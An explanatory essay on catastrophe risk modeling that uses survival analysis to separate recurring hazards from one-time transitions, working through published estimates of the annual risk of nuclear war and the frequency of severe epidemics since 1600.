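# Recurring hazards and one-time transitions in catastrophe risk modeling

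## Annual rates, one-time chances and the mathematics of survival

Catastrophe risk modeling tries to estimate the probability of events that could kill a large share of humanity, or all of it, such as nuclear wars, pandemics, asteroid impacts and, more recently, accidents with very capable AI. Its methods come mostly from actuaries and reliability engineers, who have plentiful data on deaths and equipment failures. Catastrophe modelers have only a handful of cases, and none for the worst outcomes. They usually state their results as annual probabilities, which suit a risk that recurs every year, such as nuclear war, but are poorly suited to a danger that humanity meets once, during a transition from one condition to another. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did or more, may be a one-time danger.

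Suppose one risk of catastrophe is a constant 0.105 percent a year, and another is a one-time 10 percent chance in year 50. Each gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over the first century. Over 1,000 years, the constant risk adds up to about 65 percent, while the one-time risk stays at 10 percent. Restating the one-time risk as "0.105 percent a year" therefore gives the right total for the first century but the wrong one for any other period. Describing the constant risk as "10 percent this century" is accurate but can mislead, because it leaves out the further 10 percent risk that survivors face in the next century.

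### Hazard rate, cumulative hazard and the survival curve

Survival analysis, the statistical study of the time until an event, uses three quantities to distinguish recurring hazards from one-time transitions. The hazard rate, λ(t), is the chance per unit of time that the event happens at time t, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard rate added up from the start to time t. The survival curve, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t.

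The hazard rate is conditional on the event not having happened yet. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) contrasts it with the plain rate of deaths per year, which falls as survivors become scarce, even when each survivor is in as much danger as ever. The hazard rate does not have to fall, because it is calculated only over the cases still at risk.

To get from the hazard rate to the survival curve, cut the period into many short slices of length Δt. The chance of getting through one slice is about 1 − λ(t)Δt, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of those terms. For a small number x, 1 − x is very nearly e^(−x), so the product turns into e raised to minus the sum of all the λ(t)Δt. That sum is the cumulative hazard, and so

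S(t) = e^(−H(t)),

which makes the probability of catastrophe by time t equal to 1 − e^(−H(t)). For the constant risk, a century gives H = 0.105 and a survival probability of 0.90. A thousand years gives H = 1.05 and a survival probability of 0.35. Adding up the annual percentages would have produced a 105 percent chance of catastrophe, which is nonsense as a probability but perfectly good as a cumulative hazard.

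The same equation covers the one-time gamble. Sandberg treats a one-time risk as an impulse of hazard, infinitely tall and infinitely thin, that multiplies the survival curve by a factor w when it occurs. Here w, the surviving share, is 0.9, so the cumulative hazard H jumps by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Both risks therefore give the same H by the end of the century, and the total probability of survival depends only on H.

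If nobody knows the date of the gamble, the survival curve falls gradually instead of all at once, though the total drop stays the same size. Hazard rates read off such a curve are easy to misinterpret. A smooth decline over thirty years can describe a single gamble, and the "annual risk" for any given year then mostly reflects guesses about timing.

### What a constant hazard implies

With a constant hazard rate λ, the probability of surviving to time t is S(t) = e^(−λt). If a world has already lasted s years, its chance of lasting another century is e^(−λ(s+100)) / e^(−λs), which simplifies to e^(−100λ). This doesn't depend on s, a property statisticians call memorylessness. At 0.105 percent a year, the chance is 90 percent whether the world has lasted ten years or ten thousand. The expected remaining lifetime also stays constant at 1/λ, or about 950 years.

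People's annual risk of death rises as they grow old. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that life expectancy would be around 1,400 years if mortality stayed at that rate for life. A 1,000-year-old would then have the same remaining life expectancy as a 20-year-old.

A constant hazard, however small, also makes catastrophe certain in the limit, because the cumulative hazard grows without bound and the survival probability S(t) goes to zero. A rate of one in a million per year only delays catastrophe, by a million years on average.

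A permanent chance of survival requires the cumulative hazard, H, to stay below some finite ceiling for all time. The survival curve then never drops below e raised to minus that ceiling. A single gamble meets this condition trivially, but a continuing risk meets it only if its hazard falls fast enough. The table gives the chance that catastrophe has happened by each date. Two rows show the risks already described. Two more show risks that start at 0.105 percent a year and decline, one by halving every century and the other more slowly, in proportion to 1/(1 + t/100), where t is in years.

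| Risk | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.105% a year | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | certain |
| One 10% gamble in year 50 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Starts at 0.105%, halves every century | 7% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Starts at 0.105%, falls as 1/(1 + t/100) | 7% | 22% | 39% | certain |

For the halving risk, the total cumulative hazard is 0.152, which leaves an 86 percent chance of surviving forever. For the slow decline, H grows with the logarithm of time, without limit. The word "certain" in the last column can mislead, because the slowly declining risk still leaves a 38 percent chance that nothing has happened after a million years. For a planner, the shape of the curve over the next few centuries matters more than its limit.

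Sandberg describes one mechanism that could reduce a hazard quickly enough. If a disaster ends humanity only by killing everyone, and the population grows exponentially, then the chance of a large enough disaster shrinks exponentially. In some scenarios humanity dies out early, while the population is small, but in many of the others it survives essentially forever. The argument fails if disasters grow along with the population, or if they strike every settlement at once, as a pandemic might.

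A constant hazard seems to be a decent approximation for species. The biologist Leigh Van Valen claimed in 1973 that extinction rates stay constant within a family of organisms. A 1995 analysis of fossil foraminifera, tiny shelled sea creatures, found a slightly better fit with a hazard that rises slowly with the age of the species, from 0.08 per million years at age one million to 0.17 at forty million. Sandberg reviews both and concludes that natural species survival is roughly exponential.

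### Stationary risks, base rates and exchangeable trials

A risk is stationary when its hazard rate does not change over time, and nonstationary when it does. The essay *Stable and Unstable Risks* contrasts the chance of a killer asteroid, which on a basic view is about the same every year, with some other risks whose likelihood fluctuates, often dramatically.

Stationarity lets a modeler learn from a long record without a catastrophe. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use only the fact that Homo sapiens has existed for at least 200,000 years to conclude that the annual probability of extinction from natural causes is almost guaranteed to be below one in 14,000 and likely to be below one in 87,000. Such bounds come from the survival formula. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−2.3), or about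 10 percent, and at one in 14,000 it is less than one in a million.

Nobody could be around to observe a record that ended in human extinction, so our survival so far might be very weak evidence that the risk is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues judge that this survivorship bias is unlikely to affect their bounds, and they note that the bounds agree with mammalian extinction rates and the typical lifespans of related species. A limit that is harder to overcome is that the 200,000-year record is evidence only about dangers that are no worse today than they were for most of that time. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), told the interviewer Andy Fitch that the risks humanity poses to itself rose above the natural background only with the atomic bomb. The useful record for nuclear weapons therefore begins in the 1940s.

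A base rate is the frequency of an event in a set of past cases that a modeler treats as comparable. It helps predict the next case only if past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning similar enough that their order carries no information. The order of ten thousand asteroid-free years carries none, but the order of the years since 1945 carries a good deal because arsenals, alliances and warning systems kept changing.

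Exchangeability also resolves an apparent conflict with memorylessness. A quiet century does not change a constant hazard, but it should lower a modeler's estimate of that hazard. Suppose annual rates of 0.1 percent and 1 percent initially seem equally likely, giving an average of 0.55 percent. The chance of a quiet century is 90 percent under the low rate and 37 percent under the high one. After such a century, the probability of the high rate falls to about 29 percent, and the average estimate falls to 0.36 percent. Modelers cannot learn about a one-time gamble this way in advance, and what humanity learns by surviving it has little use unless another gamble of the same kind follows.

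Even when trials are exchangeable, estimating a small probability takes a great many of them. In the same interview, Ord says that for a 1 percent chance, a researcher might need a thousand opportunities and ten occurrences before the real probability starts to become clear. Even then the estimate is rough, because a count of ten random events has a typical error of about three either way. If no events have occurred, the data provide only an upper bound. A hundred quiet years make a constant hazard above 3 percent a year implausible, since a rate that high would allow such a run only one time in twenty, but they hardly help distinguish a hazard of 0.1 percent from zero. For existential risks, Ord says, people have to rely on what he calls evidential probabilities, which are based on the best available evidence, inductive reasoning and some forward thinking. He admits that scientists are less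 comfortable with these probabilities and that using them carries its own risk of overreaction.

The choice of comparison cases can affect an estimate more than any other factor. Freitas-Groff (2023) looked for base rates that might bear on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Different ways of combining and interpreting the comparison classes gave prior probabilities of AGI-caused human extinction by 2070 from one in 10,000 to one in six, a difference of more than 1,600-fold. With a range this wide, the estimate depends mostly on what one decides AGI resembles. Freitas-Groff still concludes that the concern does not depend on pure speculation, and that most of the classes do not support a probability of doom above 50%.

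### Failures per hour and failures per demand

Reliability engineers have long distinguished between continuing and one-time risk. A hospital's emergency diesel generator, for example, can fail to start when the power goes out, or it can start and then break down while running. Engineers describe a failure to start with a dimensionless probability per demand, because the risk comes from the act of starting. They describe breakdowns with a failure rate per hour of running, because the risk continues for as long as the engine runs.

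In a made-up but reasonable example, the generator fails to start once in 100 demands and breaks down once in 1,000 running hours. The chance that it fails during a 24-hour blackout is 1 − 0.99 × e^(−0.024), or about 3.3 percent. For a ten-day blackout, the chance rises to 22 percent because the generator has to run longer, while the chance that it fails to start remains 1 percent.

Converting a per-demand probability into an annual rate requires the number of demands in a year. If the chance of a starting failure is 1 percent per blackout, one blackout a month gives 0.12 expected failures a year. If there is only ever one blackout, the total chance of failure is 1 percent, and an annual rate is not worth stating. *Handling Time-Cumulated Risk Measures Through Frequencies and Probabilities*, part of a textbook on risk modeling, advises generally that a thorough risk measure should specify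 its time basis. "Ten percent" on its own could mean per century, per crisis or per attempt.

Many catastrophes combine an annual rate with a one-time chance. In the simplest model in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, disasters arrive at a rate λ per year and each has a probability p of wiping out the species, so the survival curve is e^(−pλt). The arrival rate works like the running hours, and p works like the starting failure. p is a conditional probability of catastrophe, meaning the chance of catastrophe given that some earlier event, here a disaster, has occurred. If disasters occur once every 95 years on average and each has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, the annual risk is again a constant 0.105 percent.

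A near miss is an event that could have led to the catastrophe but did not. Near misses are far more common than catastrophes, so counting them gives a good estimate of λ fairly quickly, but they are much weaker evidence about p. If each disaster has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving ten of them is 35 percent, so ten escapes are little evidence against that figure. Even if the chance were one in four, ten escapes in a row would happen about 6 percent of the time.

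### State risk and step risk

State risk comes from being in a condition and accumulates with the time spent in it, while step risk comes from moving to a new condition. Bostrom gave them these names, now the usual ones, in *Superintelligence* (2014, chapter 14), although the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* says Nick Beckstead had mentioned the idea a year earlier. Ord draws the same distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* but calls step risk "transition risk".

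Asteroids are the standard example of state risk. Unless someone learns to deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could. A step risk, by contrast, begins when the transition does, and its total generally does not depend on how long the transition takes. Bostrom's medical comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes both. A patient with severe heart disease has a small risk of dying each day, and that risk accumulates. Bypass surgery carries a much larger risk during the operation, but if it goes well, the daily risk drops.

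Reducing a state risk early is worth more than making the same reduction later, because the lower hazard applies to more years. For step risks, according to the EA Forum entry, there is no general presumption for or against delay, and the choice depends on whether waiting makes the step safer. Separate formal models address how fast to go when a step would also end a state risk.

The same entry argues, less convincingly, that most of the danger lies in transitions because human-made risks are by far the larger share of the total and tend to be step risks, while natural risks tend to be state risks. But some human-made risks persist after the initial step. Inventing nuclear weapons was a step, and the danger of nuclear war has accumulated for as long as the arsenals have existed, so counting human-made risks is a poor way to count step risks. AI may not fit neatly into either category. Bostrom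 concedes that superintelligence might arrive through many small advances and deployments rather than a single launch, and he uses a discrete launch because it makes the trade-offs easier to see.

Asteroid risk is both recurring and stationary, but these are separate properties, because a risk can recur every year at a rate that changes from year to year. Suppose a century has ninety calm years with a risk of 0.02 percent each and ten tense years with a risk of 0.87 percent each. The cumulative hazard is 0.018 + 0.087 = 0.105, the same as for the constant risk, so the chance of catastrophe is again 10 percent. The average of 0.105 percent a year is correct for the century as a whole, but it is about five times too high for the calm years and eight times too low for the tense ones. Someone deciding in a tense year whether to put bombers on alert needs that year's rate of 0.87 percent, not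 the average.

So the labels do not settle much, and a modeler has to put four questions to each case:

1. What base rate exists? This depends on finding past occasions that are exchangeable with the next one, and on how many there are.
2. What do near misses show? They may reveal how often the danger arises, how often it gets past the last safeguard, or neither.
3. What does an annual probability mean? It may be a steady hazard, an average over good and bad years, or a one-time chance spread over dates that nobody knows.
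4. Does survival analysis fit? The equation S(t) = e^(−H(t)) always holds, but someone still has to supply the hazard rate, and for some dangers there is no data from which to draw its shape.

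## Nuclear war as a constant annual risk

Nuclear war can break out in any year in which the arsenals exist, so the cumulative risk grows with time, as it does for other state risks. The historical record is short and includes no nuclear exchange between two nuclear-armed countries, but it does include many crises and false alarms. Much of the work on the annual probability of nuclear war is an attempt to estimate it from these events.

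### Why the probability needs a period

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, has published estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war since 2008. He argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that "the probability of a nuclear war" is meaningless without a time period. At 1 percent a year, a child born today has a 57 percent chance of experiencing a nuclear war during an 85-year life. At one in 100 million a year, which Hellman compares to the rate for an extinction-level asteroid, the chance is under one in a million.

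Former US defense secretaries James Schlesinger and Robert McNamara disagreed about whether the world can live with the risk. Schlesinger thought the country would need nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", while McNamara thought that keeping it indefinitely would destroy nations. Hellman thinks the candidate rates are so far apart that even an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten, or even a hundred, would help to decide between them.

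He starts counting in 1955, when by his figures both superpowers already had thousands of warheads. Hellman (2012) started around 1960 instead in a course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, because the earlier arsenals seemed to him too small for deterrence in today's sense.

Hellman also assumes a constant hazard rate, which he calls a time-invariant model, though he grants that the rate was not constant in the past. He estimates that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 percent of all the risk since 1955 but only 0.13 percent of the time, which would make that month's hazard rate almost 80 times the average. But nobody knows which future years will contain such a month, so a forecaster has no basis for giving them different risks.

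That concession may matter more than Hellman suggests. At an average of 1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard for the 66 years he counts is 0.66. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even, which is a cumulative hazard of 0.41 to 0.69 for that episode alone. If Kennedy was right and meant full-scale nuclear war, then either the rest of the era was fairly safe or the average was higher than 1 percent.

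### Seventy-one quiet years

No nuclear war occurred in the 71 years from 1955 to 2026. If the annual hazard rate λ was constant over that period, the probability of this record is e^(−71λ), which falls to 5 percent when λ is about 3/71. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 4.2 percent a year. Because the record contains no events, it sets no lower bound above zero.

To get a probability out of the record, a modeler has to start from some view of which rates were plausible beforehand. A flat prior treats all of them as equally plausible. After 71 quiet years, each rate λ keeps a weight proportional to e^(−71λ), the chance it gave to what actually happened. Averaging the chance of t more quiet years, e^(−λt), over those weights gives

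S(t) = 71 / (71 + t).

The chance of war in the next year is then 1/72, or 1.4 percent, and the chance over the next century is 100/171, or 58 percent.

Applying a fixed rate of 1/72 to every year of the century gives a 1 − (71/72)^100, or 75 percent, chance of nuclear war. This model would still use 1/72 after 170 years of peace. The flat-prior calculation also starts at 1/72, but each quiet year lowers its estimate for the next, though not the true rate. After 99 quiet years, the estimate for the hundredth is 1/171. The chance of a quiet century is therefore 71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × … × 170/171, which simplifies to 71/171.

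The choice of prior matters a good deal. Another standard prior, proportional to 1/√λ, gives more weight to small rates and lowers the chance of war to 0.7 percent for next year and 36 percent for the century. The start date matters much less. With the flat prior, the chance for the century is 55 percent counting from 1945 and 60 percent counting from 1960.

The figure 1/72 also appears, by coincidence, in Baum, de Neufville and Barrett's *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018), where it instead represents one nuclear war, the Second World War, in the 72 years that nuclear weapons had then existed. They reject it as an estimate of the present rate because the United States invented the bomb during that war and used it when no enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and neither circumstance can recur in the same form.

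Hellman brackets the rate from both sides. The table shows what several constant rates imply.

| Annual probability of nuclear war | Chance of 71 quiet years | Chance of war in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 12% | 95% |
| 1% | 49% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 81% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, calls a 10 percent annual risk of full-scale nuclear war almost surely too high, since the chance of getting through sixty years without one would have been less than 1 in 500. He thinks 0.1 percent is too low, because it would mean that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before such a war. That leaves 1 percent as the nearest power of ten, representing a range of about 0.3 to 3 percent.

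The top half of this bracket rests on data, and the bottom half on a judgment about crises that Hellman explains in the longer chapter. One crisis as bad as Cuba in 66 years suggests fifteen in a thousand years, and he finds it likely that at least one of them would end in nuclear war. His floor of 0.1 percent a year corresponds to a 6 or 7 percent chance of war in each crisis, so it holds only if the true chance is higher than that. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the danger in 1962 at one in 100. At those odds, fifteen crises give a 14 percent chance of war in a thousand years, or about 0.015 percent a year.

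Some critics say nobody can quantify the risk of an event that has never happened. In a 2021 reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman conceded that nobody can tell a risk of 1 percent a year from 2 percent, but argued that the risk still has an upper and a lower bound. He's right about the upper bound, but the record of years without nuclear war can't be used to set the lower one, because the chance of 71 such years is nearly the same whether the annual risk is 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent.

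### Multiplying along the chain

Hellman's first estimate, from 2008, was less direct. He considered only one way for a war to start, a crisis involving Cuba, and divided it into four steps, which the 2012 handout describes.

Hellman counted three events in fifty years that could have set off a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a rate of 6 percent a year. The United States began deploying missiles in Turkey in 1961. In the 1980s, President Reagan threatened to blockade Cuba again, which would have broken one of the promises that ended the 1962 crisis. The American plan for missile defenses in Eastern Europe also came close, in Hellman's opinion, to provoking a crisis. Only the missiles in Turkey led to an actual crisis, so he estimated a one in three chance that such an event would lead to one.

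The remaining steps have no frequencies behind them. For the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, Hellman collected the opinions of people who had been in the room in 1962. They ran from Bundy's 1 percent to Kennedy's upper figure of 50 percent, and he used 10 to 50 percent. He took the same range for the chance that a first use grows into full-scale war. The product is

0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005,

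or 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. Hellman treats this as a lower bound, because wars can start in places other than Cuba. In an American Physical Society newsletter, Hellman compared it to living among at least 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, counting each as a one-in-a-million risk per year.

He discards Bundy's low figure because Bundy and Kennedy's other advisers didn't know that the Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and they gave little thought to the battlefield nuclear weapons on the island for use against an American invasion. Those are good reasons to go above 1 percent, but they don't establish how far above. Including Bundy's figure would lower the bottom of the final range tenfold, to 0.002 percent a year.

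Baum and colleagues praise the chain of steps for using more historical evidence, since the early steps have happened even though the last ones have not. I'm not sure it adds as much evidence as it appears to.

Multiplying the rate of starting events by the fraction that became crises gives the rate of crises, so the number of starting events cancels out. If one of three starting events in fifty years became a crisis, the rate is one crisis in fifty years, and it would be the same if there had been ten starting events and one crisis. Separating the two steps helps identify places to intervene, but it gives the same estimate as counting crises directly. Hellman has since merged the steps into a single rate of major crises, arguing that fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

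### What near misses can add

The Concorde illustrates how near misses can help estimate the risk of an accident that has not yet happened. It had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when one of the planes burst a tire on runway debris, which ruptured a fuel tank. The fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Hellman points out that Concorde tire failures had ruptured fuel tanks before. The tires had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on subsonic airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. An analyst could have used data from other aircraft to estimate how likely a leak was to cause a fire, and a fire to cause a crash.

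The general formula adds up such sequences:

λ(war) = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₙpₙ.

Each λ is the rate of one kind of precursor, such as a false alarm or a conventional war, and each p is the conditional probability of catastrophe given that precursor. We can estimate the λs from history, but the ps are harder to estimate because there is no other group of nuclear powers to provide data. Hellman suggests substitutes, such as past failures of non-nuclear deterrence, including the start of the First World War, and war games that ended in nuclear exchanges. We don't know how well a war game predicts what a real president would do.

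He also compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means war. A coin that always lands directly on tails suggests a lower risk than one that sometimes teeters on its edge first. So the evidence a near miss provides depends on how close it came to war, which someone has to judge case by case.

### False alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents the most detailed model of a single kind of precursor. It defines an inadvertent war as one that begins when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack.

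On the American side, a warning from one sensor system leads to a Missile Display Conference, where operators investigate it. If a second system confirms the warning, such as radar after satellite, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. Only a high-confidence warning leads to a Missile Attack Conference, where the president hears a briefing and decides whether to launch. In the model, the Russian procedure is roughly equivalent. In a crisis, the standard of evidence drops, and a single warning that operators fail to explain in time can be enough.

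| Input | Value in the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russia crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's counts |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuba, 1962 |
| Warnings from one sensor system | 43 to 255 a year | US figures, 1977–1983 |
| Warnings that a second system confirms | none or two a year | US figures, 1977–1983 |
| Time to decide | from about zero to half an hour | earlier studies of missile flight times |
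| Nuclear terrorist attack | a wide range | a survey of security experts |

Barrett and colleagues had no observed failures from which to estimate two inputs, the chance that a confirmed warning reaches the president and the chance that a leader then launches. For each, they started from a flat prior on the probability and updated it on the cases in which nothing went wrong. After n harmless cases, this method gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). They knew of only one alarm that had led a leader to consider launching, the Norwegian research rocket that Russian radar picked up in 1995, and for one harmless case the formula gives one in three.

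Running the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from these ranges produced a mean annual risk of 2 percent and a median of 0.9 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders never believe an alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

Alarm counts have the same weakness as Hellman's starting events. Suppose that in 37 years there are n confirmed warnings and none reaches the president. The rate of warnings is n/37 a year and the average chance that one gets through is 1/(n + 2), so the expected rate of alarms reaching the president is n/(n + 2) divided by 37. This is 2.3 percent a year with ten warnings and 2.6 percent with a hundred. Ten times as many warnings hardly change the estimate, because each one is both another chance for disaster and more evidence that the safeguards work. Barrett and colleagues saw this effect in their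 tests, where cutting the false-alarm rate reduced the estimated risk less than proportionally.

Their check against history is also weak, because almost any estimate would pass it. The 37 years without an inadvertent war from 1975 to 2012 would justify rejecting a mean estimate above 8 percent a year, and theirs is well below that. By 2026 the threshold falls to 5.7 percent, which casts some doubt on the top of their interval but not on their mean.

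With average inputs, the two countries are in crisis about 0.16 percent of the time, yet crises account for about half of the mean risk. The hazard rate in a crisis is therefore about 600 times the rate in calm periods. In an older study, *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) looked only at crises. They concluded that under a policy of launching on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 percent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Converting that probability into an annual risk requires an estimate of how often long crises happen.

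Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to ranges and trends than to particular outputs. Their comparisons between policies are probably the most useful results, because errors that affect both sides of a comparison partly cancel, but remain in the overall risk estimate. For example, if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, because leaders would have more time to find out that an alarm was false.

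### Fourteen routes to war

False alarms are one of several routes to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues tried to cover all of them. They first divided nuclear wars into those a state starts knowingly and those it starts believing someone has already attacked it.

The deliberate branch has six scenarios. A conventional war between nuclear powers, a proxy war or a crisis can each escalate either because leaders want it to or against their wishes. The mistaken branch has eight scenarios. Four involve a real nuclear explosion that was not an act of war: an unauthorized detonation, a terrorist bomb, an accident at home or an accident abroad. The other four are false alarms caused by military exercises, harmless events such as rocket launches, human error or faulty equipment.

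A catalogue of 60 historical incidents accompanies these scenarios. They range from the Cuban missile crisis to obscure cases, such as the nuclear depth charges that two British aircraft carriers took toward the Falklands in 1982 because unloading them would have delayed the fleet. Its compilers expect the catalogue to be more complete for incidents involving conventional war and the United States than for those involving nuclear terrorism.

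The paper gives no probability of nuclear war, because any figure would require an assessment of how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about that. Some argue that many incidents came very close, others that none has since 1945. Accounts of individual incidents also differ, as with the Soviet submarine B-59, which American destroyers forced to surface with small depth charges on 27 October 1962. In one account, its captain ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In another, Arkhipov helped calm the captain down, but the submarine never came close to launching.

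Hellman, who accepts the more alarming account with a caveat, thinks 25 percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would have been used, since one of the two officers wanted to use it. He applies similar reasoning to Kosovo in 1999, where a British general refused an American superior's order that might have led to fighting with Russian troops. His starting estimate there is 50 percent because one of the two generals was willing. These numbers are placeholders, which he presents as rough, and multiplying several of them together doesn't make the result more reliable. Giving no number seems more defensible for the catalogue as it stands, although a government that has to set alert levels will act on an implicit number anyway.

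### Crises, changing systems and missing observers

The formula for adding up precursors is sound, but it is usually applied as if incidents were independent, which they are not. On the day of the B-59 encounter, a Soviet missile also shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the second plane, and the American fighters that went to protect it carried nuclear missiles. Counting these three incidents as separate trials overstates how much we have learned from surviving them, since the same two leaders were trying to avoid war in all three.

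Multiplying the average rate of false alarms by the average chance that one causes war also underestimates the risk if the two rise together. High tension makes false alarms more frequent and makes leaders more likely to believe them. Suppose that 99 percent of the time, alarms occur at a rate of one a year and each has a 0.01 percent chance of causing war. The other 1 percent of the time, they occur at a rate of ten a year and each has a 10 percent chance. The true average risk is about 1 percent a year, but multiplying the average alarm rate by the average chance over time gives 0.12 percent, which is too low by a factor of about eight. Barrett and colleagues avoid most of this error by modeling calm and crisis separately, but they still treat alarms within each period as independent.

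Their alarm data are also from 1977 to 1983, because the US command stopped publishing the figures in the mid-1980s. Sensors, procedures and governments have changed since. They suspect that their crisis rate, based mostly on the Cold War, is too high for later years, but add that relations could get worse again.

Hellman raised his rate when relations got worse. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he wrote that the world had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before the war in Ukraine, and was now pulling the trigger once for every year the war dragged on. With a six-chambered revolver, the annual risk rises from about 1.2 percent to 17 percent. A time-invariant model makes sense for a forecaster with no news, but even Hellman, its main advocate, set it aside in response to the war.

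The survivorship bias that might affect the 200,000-year record of human survival might also affect the record of years without nuclear war. Following work by Milan Ćirković and others, Baum and colleagues take this effect, known as the anthropic shadow, as a reason to suspect that the ongoing risk of nuclear war is higher than that record suggests. If the risk were 3 percent a year, the chance of 71 years without nuclear war would be 12 percent. If it were 0.1 percent a year, the chance would be 93 percent. Normally, 71 such years would therefore be evidence for the lower rate, by about eight to one. But if any nuclear war would have killed every possible observer, all observers would see a record without one whatever the rate, so on this reasoning the record is not evidence for either rate over the other.

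The argument is weakest where it takes the observers' existence for granted. Observers are eight times as likely to be alive at the lower rate, and a modeler who counts their survival as evidence recovers the eight-to-one ratio in favor of that rate. Theorists of anthropic reasoning still dispute whether it can be counted. The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because the full anthropic shadow requires a war with no survivors. Hellman expects a full-scale war to kill more than a billion people, which could leave billions of others to record it. The record contains no such war because none has happened.

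### Is nuclear war inevitable?

In *Nuclear War*, Hellman describes deterrence as a gamble that people will never do what they are always ready to do. If the annual probability of war is above zero and never falls, the gamble must eventually fail, and it will tend to fail sooner if the probability rises. The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish how soon war is likely. At 1 percent a year, the cumulative chance of war passes 50 percent after 69 years and 99 percent after about 460. At 0.01 percent a year, it takes nearly 7,000 years to reach 50 percent.

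The premise most open to challenge is that the risk never falls. In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) studied a risk that shrinks every year. If it shrinks by a constant factor, the probability that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting level. A risk that starts at 1 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current value each year has a cumulative hazard of about 0.2, so the chance of war over all future time is 18 percent. If it falls by only 1 percent of its current value each year, the chance is 63 percent. The paper's numerical results also show the particular importance of the reduction factor.

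The decline has to continue, though. Avenhaus and colleagues also show that war eventually becomes certain if the yearly percentage cut in risk shrinks at a constant rate. Suppose the 1 percent risk falls by 5 percent of itself in the first year, and each later percentage cut is 5 percent smaller than the one before. The risk then levels off at about 0.36 percent a year, which still makes war inevitable in the long run.

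We can't tell from the record whether such a decline has been under way. The chance of 71 years without nuclear war is 49 percent if the annual risk has been 1 percent since 1955, and 82 percent if it started at 1 percent and fell by 5 percent of its value each year. That favors the decline by less than two to one, and views about arms control or relations between the nuclear powers can easily outweigh it.

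At that pace, the risk would also have to fall steadily by a factor of about 170 each century, with no serious reversals. Using Hellman's roulette figure, a single year like 2022 adds 0.18 to the cumulative hazard, almost as much as the declining risk would add over the entire future.

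## Epidemics since 1600 as a recurring hazard with a changing rate

Epidemics, like nuclear wars, can start in any year, but hundreds of epidemics are on record, so a modeler can measure how their rate has changed instead of assuming a constant one. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) did this in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, using a method first developed for extreme rainfall. Press accounts popularized two figures from the paper, a 2 percent chance each year of another pandemic like COVID-19 and a 38 percent chance of experiencing one for someone born in 2000. These figures describe different events, and the calculation behind them contained an error that the researchers corrected in 2023.

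### Which epidemics count

The record contains 476 epidemics from 1600 to the present. Marani and colleagues used only the 395 that occurred by 1945 to estimate severity. They had death tolls for 182 of these. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and only the dates and duration are known for the remaining 105.

They merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease, such as the European plagues of the 17th and 18th centuries, so that each entry represents a fresh emergence. They left out ongoing epidemics, including HIV/AIDS, malaria and COVID-19. They also left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, which is the main reason the severity data stop in 1945. They made both exclusions so that the data would reflect the pathogens and how they spread, not treatments or other interventions.

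The 1600 start date probably makes the worst epidemics look rarer than they are, because it leaves out the Black Death. William Pan, one of the researchers, said in *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, an article from the Singapore medical school Duke-NUS, that the data originally went back to the High Middle Ages. The team settled on 1600 because public records of deaths became more common around then, which makes the data more consistent. Longer records exist but are coarser. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* (2025) covers 2,500 years and sorts 1,776 records into three levels of consequence, which would be too few to fit a severity curve.

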